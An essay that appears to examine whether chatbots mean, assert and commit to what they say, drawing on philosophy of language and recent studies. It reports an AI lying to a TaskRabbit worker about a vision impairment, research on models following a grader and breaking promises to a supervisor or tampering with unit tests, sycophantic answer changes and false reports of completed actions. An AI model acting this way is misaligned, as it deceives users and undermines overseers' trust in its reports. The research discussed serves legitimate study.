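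GPT-4 provided one suggestive case. In a safety test, it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to write out its reasoning, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

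A lie of this kind can meet Grice's conditions. A liar who says she can't see well hides that this is false, but she wants the worker to recognise that she is telling him so, and to believe her partly for that reason. But this is a single anecdote, and people had given GPT-4 the goal that the lie served. The written reasoning may also just imitate how people describe such plans. We would learn more from an experiment that changed the supposed aim and checked whether the behaviour changed too.

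### An aim that concerns the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran an experiment of this kind on a different aim. They wanted to know how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This dependence is normally hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers.

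The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents only described the preferences and never showed a model acting on them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers chose training over the simpler method of putting the preferences in the prompt because the model might have treated them as false or recognised a test.

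For a style f, the researchers calculated:

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

R is the proportion of solutions written in style f. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. The reversal matters because changing only the grader's preference had been inconclusive. The model could infer that users shared that preference and change its style to suit them.

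The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, though the model trained to please users came out as slightly favouring the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more. The gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

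One task involved a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep its word or break it to complete the task. This time the documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the proportion of roughly 300 trials in which the model broke the promise:

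| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it took the grader to reward. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by tampering with the unit tests. This training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 in another model, Kimi K2.5.

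The evidence for the trend comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions of o3 had not had the safety training that a public assistant gets. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs. But the experiment is much better evidence of an aim than a transcript is, because the researchers varied what the model believed about the grader and its behaviour changed accordingly.

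Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from inside other models. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally represents training tasks differently depending on how easy they are to cheat on. When researchers steered the model against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Readers' projection can't produce these states, and at least in Fable 5 they help explain what the model does. They make it hard to maintain that training leaves a network with nothing like an aim.

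### Who the aim is for

Premise 3 is that learning to predict text doesn't produce communicative intentions. An aim of satisfying a grader need not be a communicative intention either. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late version of o3 plans to promise that it will never use the tool and then to use it, which it calls "explicit deception". The plan depends on what the promise means, since it contrasts what the promise rules out with what the model is about to do. But the reasoning in the published extract is about passing the tests and doesn't mention getting the supervisor to believe the promise. The task also required the model to make a promise.

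A student who writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" in an exam means what she writes, because she wants the examiner to recognise that she is giving this as her answer. She isn't trying to inform the examiner, who already knows. If a friend later reads her exam paper and learns what Spain's capital is, she hasn't told him. A chatbot whose aim concerned a human rater might be in a similar position. Something would mean the words, contrary to the no-speaker view, but the user would be reading an answer intended for the rater.

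The comparison fails when the grader is a program that runs unit tests. Such a program doesn't recognise intentions, so nobody could pass its tests by getting it to recognise theirs. A student taking a machine-marked multiple-choice test also has an aim, but she isn't trying to communicate with the machine.

Højmark and colleagues measured a preference for one authority over another, mainly in coding, and they stress that a model may behave differently in ordinary chat. Their results therefore don't show that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is usually addressed to a grader, but they do show that an aim acquired in training can concern something other than the reader. To show that a reply is meant for the user, we would need evidence that its content depends on what that particular user believes or understands.

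Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other dispositions. Researchers could give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what a group of users already knows, while telling both that the grader ignores whether users understand. If each copy still adjusted its explanations to what it believed about the users, and kept adjusting them when a user misunderstood, an aim of satisfying the grader would not explain this behavior well. The experiment would not test Grice's requirement about recognition.

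## Can a chatbot be committed to what it says?

A defender of chatbots may not need to find an aim inside the network. When a colleague says that a meeting starts at three, the others can hold her to it, whatever she intended. If the room is empty at three, she has to explain herself. Some philosophers think that speaking is taking on commitments like this one. A defender who agrees can reject premise 1, that speaking requires a communicative intention, and look instead at what happens in the conversation.

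### Keeping the score

The philosopher Charles Hamblin formalized this idea in *Fallacies* (1970). Each participant in a conversation has a commitment store, a list of statements that the others can hold her to. Claiming p adds p to her store, and withdrawing p removes it. Her store can differ from her beliefs, since it includes a lie she tells about the bank being open but not a belief she keeps to herself. In one of Hamblin's systems, a participant who is asked "Why p?" must give reasons for p or withdraw it.

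In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom argues that to assert something is to take on a duty to justify it if asked, and to license others to rely on it. He distinguishes being committed to a claim from being entitled to it. Someone who says the bank is open on Sunday, but is only guessing, is committed to the claim but not entitled to it, because she has no reason to give. People in a conversation keep track of their own and each other's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

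A speaker who makes a claim is also committed to what it implies. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the example that anyone who claims that Paris is the capital of France is also committed to France being a sovereign country. The strength of the wording matters too. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies Brandom's account to language models that make stronger claims than their evidence supports. If a chatbot writes that a drug "clearly works" on the basis of one small trial, it licenses readers to treat the matter as settled, and the error spreads to whatever they infer from it.

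### Four turns about a train

Suppose a user is planning a day trip from Madrid to Toledo, and a chatbot tells her, "The last train back leaves at 9.30, so you'll have time for dinner." She asks whether it is sure, because tomorrow is a public holiday. It replies, "I'm sorry, I was wrong. On public holidays the last train leaves at 8.15." She says that in that case she'll leave for the station at 7.45. With these invented times, the score is:

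| After | Claims in the chatbot's store | What the chatbot owes the user | What the user may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first claim | Last train at 9.30; time for dinner | Reasons, if she asks | Plan around 9.30 |
| Her challenge | The same | Reasons or a withdrawal | Wait before relying on 9.30 |
| The correction | Last train at 8.15; time for dinner | Reasons for 8.15, if she asks | Plan around 8.15 |
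| Her decision | The same | An explanation, if 8.15 is wrong and she misses the train | Leave at 7.45 and cite the chatbot |

After the correction, the chatbot is still committed to its claim about dinner because it hasn't withdrawn it. But it is no longer entitled to that claim, since its only reason for it was the later train. A careful scorekeeper would notice this, and a good conversation partner would mention it without being asked. The apology also changes the chatbot's commitments, whether or not anything is sorry, because "I was wrong" withdraws the 9.30 claim.

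When the user decides to leave at 7.45, she uses the licence the chatbot's claim gave her. If a friend asks why they have to go so early, she can say that the chatbot gave 8.15 as the time of the last train. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes a similar idea from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, that a speaker authorises her hearers to pass challenges back to her.

None of the entries in the table depends on what the chatbot wanted the user to think. But we could draw up the same table for two characters in a novel, so keeping score for a chatbot doesn't show that it has any real obligations to anyone.

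### Chatbots and toddlers

Unlike a character in a novel, a chatbot can respond when a reader challenges it. Williams and Bayne see this as one reason to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. We expect people who assert something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain their reasons, avoid contradicting it soon after, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. Williams and Bayne think advanced chatbots do all this impressively well, though not perfectly. They also note that we complain of hallucination when a chatbot gives a false answer to a factual question, but not when it writes something false in a short story. So we already treat only some of its replies as claims of fact.

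They weigh this against four objections: that chatbots don't understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, can't reason about other minds, and don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. They generally answer that these objections show a capacity to be partial rather than absent. On beliefs, they cite researchers who found directions in two models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. On intentions, they cite "function vectors", internal states that represent a task such as naming a country's capital. Researchers could start or interrupt the task by changing these states, so the states may play part of the role that intentions play in people.

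Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", meaning that they have some features of an asserter, or have them only to a degree. They compare chatbots with young children. A toddler may answer a question about her day with "zoo!", and it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went there. She may only partly understand the word, and she doesn't yet care about her reputation for accuracy. Williams and Bayne think there need be no precise moment when she becomes able to assert things, just as there need be none when she becomes able to walk. They don't claim that chatbots are just like toddlers, and they allow that new evidence could change their verdict.

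Green and Michel, whom they quote, object that asserting and promising don't come in degrees. Both sides could be partly right, because the capacity to assert or promise can develop gradually even if each claim either binds its speaker or doesn't. But a user who has missed her train wants to know whether anyone owes her an explanation, and "partly" wouldn't tell her much. With a toddler, we can ask a parent what happened at the zoo, but a chatbot's user may have nobody to ask.

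### A malfunction or a broken promise?

Gubelmann, one of the critics whom Williams and Bayne cite, denies that current language models perform speech acts. Gubelmann argues that speaking is an action, that an action requires an intention, and that the goal behind the intention has to be the agent's own. The proposed test is whether we can sensibly distinguish a system's malfunctioning from its doing something wrong on purpose. A police officer who writes down the wrong plate number may have misread it or may have written it wrong on purpose. If a chatbot gives useless advice about hunting deer, Gubelmann thinks it makes no sense to ask whether it was trying to protect the deer.

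The distinction between breaking a promise and malfunctioning now makes more sense for some models. In an experiment by Højmark and colleagues, whether a late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. An ordinary malfunction wouldn't depend on such a belief.

Gubelmann could reply that the goal came from training and wasn't the model's own. On the Kantian view that Gubelmann defends, even a single-celled organism has a goal of its own, because it works to keep itself alive, while a machine's goals are given to it by people. But it isn't obvious why keeping one's word should depend on keeping oneself alive. An employee who promises a customer a delivery by Friday is pursuing a goal that her employer set, and she has still made a promise. Gubelmann can point out that she chose to take the job, so the goal became hers. But if the choice is what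 matters, the argument needs to explain what would count as a choice by a machine, and the example of a cell doesn't help explain it.

### Who is keeping the score?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts Brandom's account and uses it to argue that only the people in a conversation with a chatbot keep score. On this view, only people decide whether an output is correct, bear commitments and answer for the consequences, and an output has no standing until people do something with it. In the train example, the chatbot supplies sentences, and only the user treats one as a claim and another as a withdrawal. Fenoglio likewise describes hallucination as a mismatch between what readers expect of a text and what the process behind it can guarantee.

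Fenoglio argues that more capable models would not change this, because the test concerns a system's position, not its behaviour. Taking on a commitment means belonging to a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another, and no benchmark could show that a model belongs to one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

However, depending on an audience doesn't distinguish chatbots from people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Austin's point that a speaker hasn't warned someone who never heard her. The model may also keep score. If the chatbot adds, unprompted, that the user won't have time for dinner after all, it has used the earlier conversation to work out which of its claims no longer hold. Fenoglio would say that this is only a causal process and doesn't amount to standing behind a claim. But human scorekeeping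 is a causal process too, so the difference has to come from the social position. Users can already challenge a chatbot and stop trusting it, but they apparently can't make it bear the consequences of a mistake.

### The argument from accountability

This gives the no-speaker view a second argument, which doesn't depend on Grice:

1. To assert something is to take on a commitment.
2. Only something that others can hold to account can take on a commitment.
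3. Others can't hold a chatbot to account.
4. Therefore, chatbots don't assert anything.

In *Wer spricht da?* ("Who is speaking?"), a lecture to linguists in February, Schlangen (2026) presented a version of this argument in which assertion requires commitment and commitment requires personhood, so assertion requires personhood. We could then conclude either that chatbots don't assert, because they aren't persons, or that they are persons, because they assert. Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on which premise we are more confident about. Most people are probably surer that a chatbot isn't a person than that it makes assertions, which favours denying that it asserts. But we face this choice only if we accept that commitment requires personhood. Schlangen accepts this because a person has reasons to care for herself, which is why others can sanction her. A chatbot's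 owner, by contrast, can restore it from a backup.

In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, Roy (2026) asks what it means to have speech without a speaker. One worry about such speech is that whatever produces it has nothing to lose. A doctor who gives careless advice may lose her patients' trust and perhaps her job, but a chatbot that gives the same advice loses nothing. This worry doesn't by itself show that chatbots assert nothing, because it could be a moral objection to speech acts that chatbots do perform. Someone could accept that a chatbot had made a user a promise and still think it wrong that the chatbot loses nothing by breaking it.

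Almotahari argues, without appealing to sanctions, that chatbots can't assert anything because they can't show a listener respect. The argument relies on the idea that when someone shows us such respect in a joint activity, we ought to return it, since otherwise we would be taking advantage of them. Almotahari claims that we don't owe present language models this respect, so they can't be showing it to us. As with Schlangen's argument, someone could reason in the other direction and conclude that we owe chatbots respect because they show it to us. The argument against assertion is therefore only as strong as the independent case that we don't owe them this respect.

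### Must a speaker have something to lose?

Philosophers disagree about what a commitment involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a speaker is liable to penalties if her assertion is false, unless she has a good excuse. It also describes Michael Rescorla's view that a speaker must defend or retract her claim when someone challenges it. A chatbot may be able to defend or retract its claims even if no penalty could affect it.

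Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter must also be capable of being sanctioned by those it interacts with. As Williams and Bayne explain, this requires that others keep track of its credibility, that it be sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots may meet every requirement except the last, which chatbots fail because they have no interests. To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings.

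Their example of the thermometer that recalibrates after complaints is meant to show why a speaker must have something to lose in order to assert anything. But Williams and Bayne point out that the thermometer also can't defend or explain a reading. The example therefore doesn't show whether it fails to assert because it has nothing to lose or because it can't give reasons. Williams and Bayne think that if the thermometer could do these things, it would be less clear that it couldn't assert anything.

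A better test is a speaker who can give reasons but has nothing to lose. Imagine a dying man with no money or family, who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him. He borrows a book from a nurse and promises to return it tomorrow. She can't make him worse off if he keeps it, but he has still made a promise, and she is entitled to ask for the book. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is still the kind of being that can have interests. But if breaking the promise doesn't have to lead to any actual loss, they need to explain why having interests matters to it.

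One explanation is that fear of losing credibility makes speakers careful, so strangers can reasonably trust them. Training might make a chatbot careful without fear, but its users have little part in that training. A user's complaint normally doesn't change the network's parameters, so she may get the chatbot to withdraw 9.30 in her own conversation while it gives the next user the same wrong time. Raters and test programs shaped the chatbot's habits during training, but Butlin and Viebahn ask whether the people it interacts with can sanction it.

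So some commitments don't seem to require the ability to suffer a loss. For a claim about a train, the chatbot may only need to be able to keep track of what it has said, justify it and withdraw it. Researchers can measure how reliably chatbots do this. A promise like "I'll remind you tomorrow" requires more, because the user needs the reminder, and even a good explanation of why it never came doesn't adequately replace it.

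### Can a company take its place?

A commitment doesn't require a body. An airline has no body or feelings, but it can promise a refund, defend its rules and withdraw an offer. Schlangen's claim that commitment requires personhood is therefore false if "person" means a living individual. If "person" includes companies, the claim may be true, but a chatbot's lack of a body is not enough to show that it isn't a person.

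However, companies do have something to lose. When the Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt, the airline had money, a reputation to protect, and managers with reasons to avoid another case. A chatbot owns nothing. A law could change that by requiring each travel chatbot to have a fund that compensates users when it gives them wrong train times. The chatbot would then be liable in something like Peirce's sense, even though nothing would suffer from the loss of the money. Fenoglio's account allows for this arrangement. It might not satisfy someone whose objection is moral, since a fund can repay a user without anything caring that she missed her train.

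Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the company that sells a chatbot often can't take on the chatbot's commitments, because a speaker owes the truth of a claim, or the keeping of a promise, to the particular person being addressed. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that gradually adapts to its owner. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six, but comes home to cold food. Amazon owes her a product that works as advertised, and this one does, because it is supposed to make mistakes and learn from them. Löhr thinks Amazon isn't the one that owes her an excuse for this particular failure.

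Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't speak or we should broaden our notion of responsibility to include them, and prefers the second, mainly because we can't easily describe our conversations with chatbots without saying that they stated or promised something. But this is weak evidence, since we also say that a clock tells the time. The oven example is more useful because it shows that a company can be responsible for a product without being committed to everything the product says. The Air Canada decision fits this, since it rested on carelessness and not on a promise.

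### Is being treated as committed enough?

In a passage that Schlangen quotes, Brandom calls commitments social statuses that people create by taking and treating individuals as committed. We wouldn't find a commitment by examining a speaker's brain, any more than we would find out what a banknote is worth by analysing its ink. Someone who follows Brandom may therefore think that chatbots are perhaps committed to what they say if enough people treat them as committed.

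A chatbot isn't committed to what it says just because one person treats it as committed. If somebody forges an email in which Ann promises to lend her neighbour a car, the neighbour may treat Ann as committed, but he is mistaken. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, raises a related problem about messages that a machine may have written. Until recently, someone who got an email promising her something or offering her a job could safely assume that a person had made the promise or offer. Now she can't be so confident, and she can't turn the email into a promise by treating it as one.

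What a whole community does matters more than what one person does. One shopkeeper who accepts a forged note doesn't turn it into money, but shells have served as money where people generally accepted them. Unlike money, commitments require their bearer to do something. Villagers could all agree to treat a statue as having promised them rain, but the statue couldn't bring the rain, explain the drought or take back the promise. A chatbot can do more. When a user asks why it gave a particular train time, she is holding it to its claim, and it can reply with a reason or a correction.

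We currently treat chatbots as committed to what they say in some ways but not in others. A user who doubts a train time the chatbot gave her questions the chatbot, but if she misses the train and wants compensation, she turns to a company. It is therefore reasonable to say that a chatbot can take on a limited commitment to a claim, in that it has to justify the claim or withdraw it. This would make it a speaker in the sense that it can answer for the words, though it might still not have meant anything by them. Even a limited commitment has to belong to something that still exists when the user comes back with her question, and "the chatbot" could refer to the character, the network or the thread of the conversation.

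## Do assistants keep to what they say, and what does the keeping?

A user who wants to rely on a chatbot's word wants to know how often it does what it said it would do, and whether it will stand by a correct answer when she doubts it. She may not care whether that word belongs to a character, a network or a conversation. Researchers measured both kinds of reliability in 2025 and 2026, and some of their results also help show what makes a chatbot keep its word when it does.

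### Promises that nothing can keep

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, begin with the promise "I will remind you tomorrow". They call a promise empty if nothing in the system's tools or set-up could carry it out. If the system has no scheduler, the promise of a reminder is empty as soon as it is made.

A promise can be empty because the system won't be running at the right time, as with the reminder. The system may also lack the means, as when a chatbot with no email tool writes "I'll email you the summary". Or it may promise what somebody else will do, as when a system that can't pass on requests writes "A colleague will call you back". Tang and colleagues also count two related failures, which are reporting an action that never happened ("Done! Reminder set") and promising something the system could do but not calling the tool that would do it.

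They collected 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and gave them to four small open models and to GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI. In the simplest set-up, the models had no tools, and the instructions didn't mention whether they would run again. In another version, the instructions added a few facts, such as "You run only when the user sends a message", but no advice. The table gives the percentage of replies that failed in any of these ways:

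| | No tools, not told | No tools, told | Scheduler, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 45.9 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.4 | 1.7 | about 3 |

When the small models had no tools, telling them about their situation nearly halved their failures, mostly because they then told the user that they couldn't do what she asked. The same kind of information made no difference when they had a scheduler. They never set the promised reminder for about 8 per cent of the promises that needed the scheduler.

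GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own, so its low figure deserves some caution. It tended to count more failures by the small models than human annotators did. Even if we resolve every such disagreement in the small models' favour, they failed in at least 31.5 per cent of replies. About half the requests came from templates, and these led to more failures than the requests taken from real voice commands.

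People also promise things they can't do, usually because they misjudge how much time they have or how well they'll remember. They seldom promise to do something at a time when they won't be there, though a temporary worker on her last day might say "I'll look into it next week" out of habit.

### A promise to Alice

Even when a system can keep a promise, it may forget it or let the wrong person cancel it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated team chats. In one, Alice asks the assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and it promises to. Other messages follow, and someone may tell it not to book the room. Only Alice, or a person she or the company has authorised, can release the assistant from its promise.

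Even when nobody cancelled, the six models failed to carry out the promise in 8 to 64 per cent of runs. Some of these failures came from a task whose request left out the text that the assistant was supposed to post. After Alice herself cancelled, the small model Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged this ("Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday") and then, in 69 per cent of runs, carried out the task anyway. Larger models rarely did that, but they often dropped the promise when a colleague with no authority told them to stop. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89 per cent of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 per cent.

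A paragraph explaining who could cancel a promise largely solved this second problem for the larger models. Keeping a written list of their promises helped with the first problem, and four of the five models tested then stopped carrying out promises that Alice had cancelled. People keep diaries for the same reason, and a busy office assistant might also have the second problem and take a colleague's word that Alice no longer needs the room.

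### Promises broken for gain

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a reason to break their word. In one of six games, several fishermen share a lake. Each announces how many fish he will take, then privately decides how many to take. If the total is too high, the lake collapses and everybody gets nothing. Across the games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases. They departed 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent when their gain would harm it.

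However, the models hadn't chosen the announcements. The prompt told each model what it had "publicly announced" and instructed it to maximise its payout. The result therefore shows that models often follow an explicit instruction over an announcement assigned to them, not that they break their own promises. Economists call such announcements "cheap talk" because nothing enforces them, and people break them too. The late version of o3 that broke its promise to a supervisor is a clearer case, because it had written the promise itself.

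### Changing an answer when the user objects

A chatbot that withdraws a train time after a user objects may be correcting a mistake or giving in. Researchers often report a single "flip rate", the proportion of answers that change under pressure, which includes both. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) counts them separately. When a user objected, the two models abandoned 42 and 43 per cent of their correct answers but corrected only 12.5 and 14 per cent of their wrong ones.

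In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran a much larger study on eleven frontier models. They showed each model a question, its earlier answer and one line from a user, then asked for the answer again. For comparison, they ran the same conversation without the user's line, since a model may change its answer without any pressure. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5 had judged all 21 times that it was acceptable to clean an open wound with water. After a user said she was fairly confident that this was wrong, the model agreed with her.

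Two models both changed their answers to arithmetic problems, but in very different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation after an objection. When it showed its working, it ended up on the correct side in about 85 to 94 per cent of replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones when a user stated the opposite view. In one conversation it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a new wrong number.

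People also yield to confident disagreement, especially when they are unsure. Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern in models answering moral questions. A user's opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when a model's own answers to a question had been divided than when they had all agreed.

A user might give an argument instead of just objecting. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) waited until a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, then showed it an argument for a wrong option. Seven models changed between 17.5 and 97.3 per cent of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4 per cent. All seven changed more answers when the prompt said that the model had written the argument in an earlier session. Step-by-step reasoning might have reduced these changes, but the researchers had switched it off.

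### What long conversations do

A model's stated positions can also shift over many turns. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. GPT-5's positions changed in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9 per cent. Reading long documents usually had smaller effects, though Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its political positions afterwards.

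A person who changes her mind during a debate isn't contradicting herself, provided she knows she has changed it. The figures don't show how often the models had good reasons for changing position. Geng and colleagues also compared the models' stated positions with their actions, such as choosing a vegan restaurant after supporting veganism, and found that the two didn't always change together. They note that people's stated beliefs and behaviour may not match what they really believe either.

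*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) found that models rarely contradicted themselves outright. The models, most of them older, had to choose at each of twenty steps between taking a small reward and waiting for a larger one. They argued both for and against waiting in 0.8 per cent of their explanations in runs where they took the small reward early, and in 2.8 per cent in runs where they took it late.

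Defending a position over a whole debate is harder than avoiding contradiction. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) kept a commitment store, much like Hamblin's, for each debater in 192 political debates. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing her own. Readers who compared excerpts ranked all nine versions of the language models above all thirteen human debaters, but the models did substantially worse when judged by their commitment stores. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, and the human debaters were students, so the comparison is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that readers' impressions are a poor guide to how well a debater has defended her commitments.

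### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

Keeping to a claim is only part of asserting it. Someone who asserts that it is raining also presents herself as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that this makes "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" absurd to assert, although it could easily be true.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models whether it made sense for a woman called Robin to say things like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than flat contradictions, as people do.

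In the researchers' next version, a teacher asks Robin to read aloud the line on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment of her own. She reads it and says she doesn't believe it. This makes sense, because reading a line aloud doesn't commit her to it. The models' acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned step by step and 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence in the same scene rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively, so the classroom setting can't explain most of the change. The models were responding to whether Robin was asserting the words or just reading them.

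But the models don't seem to have reached this result by predicting what a speaker would say. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked the models how likely Robin was to say each of several sentences. Separately, they gave the models a sentence and asked which situation Robin was probably in. Someone who interprets Robin by imagining what she would say should give matching answers to the two questions. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true but believes the opposite. Many of the models rated her unlikely to say the paradoxical sentence in that situation, but when given the sentence, they rated her fairly likely to be in it.

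Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned step by step. In the tests of wording and context, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in their reasoning more than 89 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

This is evidence about how models interpret Robin's assertions, and it doesn't show whether a model believes its own. A child can sincerely say that it is raining before she can explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence, and a philosopher who can explain it may still lie. Zheng and colleagues didn't give people the matching test, so we don't know how consistent people would be. To find out whether a model believes what it asserts, researchers would have to compare what it writes with its internal states, such as those that track whether a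 statement is true.

### A secret word that nobody chose

Sometimes a chatbot makes a claim about itself that researchers can check from outside. Suppose a user suggests a guessing game and the chatbot replies, "I've thought of a number." *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) tests such claims in 17 models by asking about each number separately. If a model had picked a number from one to ten, the proportions of "yes" answers for the ten numbers should add up to one. Most of the models nearly always answered "no", whichever number they were asked about, which suggests they had not picked one. When they did say "yes", it was most often to seven, which people also favour when asked to think of a number.

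Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which one it had chosen. The reported choice changed at least once in 94 to 100 per cent of games. GPT-4o changed its number in 43 per cent of turns without ever openly contradicting itself. A player who saw only its answers would have had no reason to suspect that it had no fixed number.

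These models were from 2024 and 2025, but Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that greater ability wouldn't solve the problem. In Hangman, one player picks a secret word and the other guesses its letters. Suppose the letters so far are "CA_", and the user guesses T. The chatbot must fill in the last letter if the word is "cat", but not if it is "car". But an ordinary chat system works out its reply from the conversation so far, which is the same in both cases and so doesn't determine which reply is correct. A reasoning model may choose a word in its hidden working, but standard chat interfaces discard that working before the next turn.

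The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A system that used "cat" in every game could play consistently, because its parameters would determine the word, but it wouldn't have chosen a word for that particular game. Baldelli and colleagues found that adding a private memory, which the system updates each turn and the user can't see, restored consistency.

So when an ordinary chat system without such a memory says that it has thought of a word, the claim is usually false, however well it plays afterwards. People make this false claim only when they are cheating. The failure is limited, because the system can keep to a claim like "The last train leaves at 8.15" by rereading it in the conversation, without a private memory.

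### Whose consistency is it?

The writer Ted Chiang argued in June 2026 that the "I" of a chatbot is a fictional character, like Julius Caesar in a script. A playwright can keep Caesar consistent throughout the play, but nobody in the audience can hold Caesar to a promise. On this view, measurements of consistency show how well the network writes its character. The view also easily explains empty promises, since a fictional assistant can offer to send a reminder whether or not the software can send one.

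Keeling and Street think it plausible that such characters really exist. One way to defend this is to use Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", on which it is reasonable to accept that something exists if supposing so lets us predict things we otherwise couldn't. Huang and Zhang's results partly test this idea. If an assistant had a generally compliant character, the models that gave in most to a stated opinion should also have given in most to a simple challenge. In free replies to the moral questions, the two were practically unrelated. But models that gave in to one wording of an opinion tended to give in to others, and the same was true of challenges. So the patterns are stable but narrower than words like "compliant" suggest. People's behaviour also varies between kinds of situation, so this is a reason to describe the character more carefully, not to deny that it exists.

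Chalmers connects the speaker with a particular conversation thread. He calls the speaker a quasi-agent, meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them. The connection with a thread fits the way chatbots keep commitments. A user who was told 8.15 in one conversation can ask about it there. If she opens a new conversation and no memory carries over, nothing in the new one will treat 8.15 as a claim already made, even if both use the same network and the same character.

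What counts as the assistant's own word also depends to a surprising degree on what is in the thread, even if the model didn't write it. Wei and colleagues wrote the promise to Alice themselves and put it in the assistant's turn, and most of the models usually kept it when nobody cancelled. A person who found a promise in her name might remember that she never made it. Huang and Zhang likewise inserted answers that the models hadn't just given, and the models favored those answers more than they would have if answering afresh.

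The thread isn't the only influence on what a model says, though. When the inserted answer was one the model rarely gave, a user's disagreement moved nine of ten models back towards their usual answer, by 32 to 77 percentage points. The words in the conversation had only partly overridden the network's own tendency.

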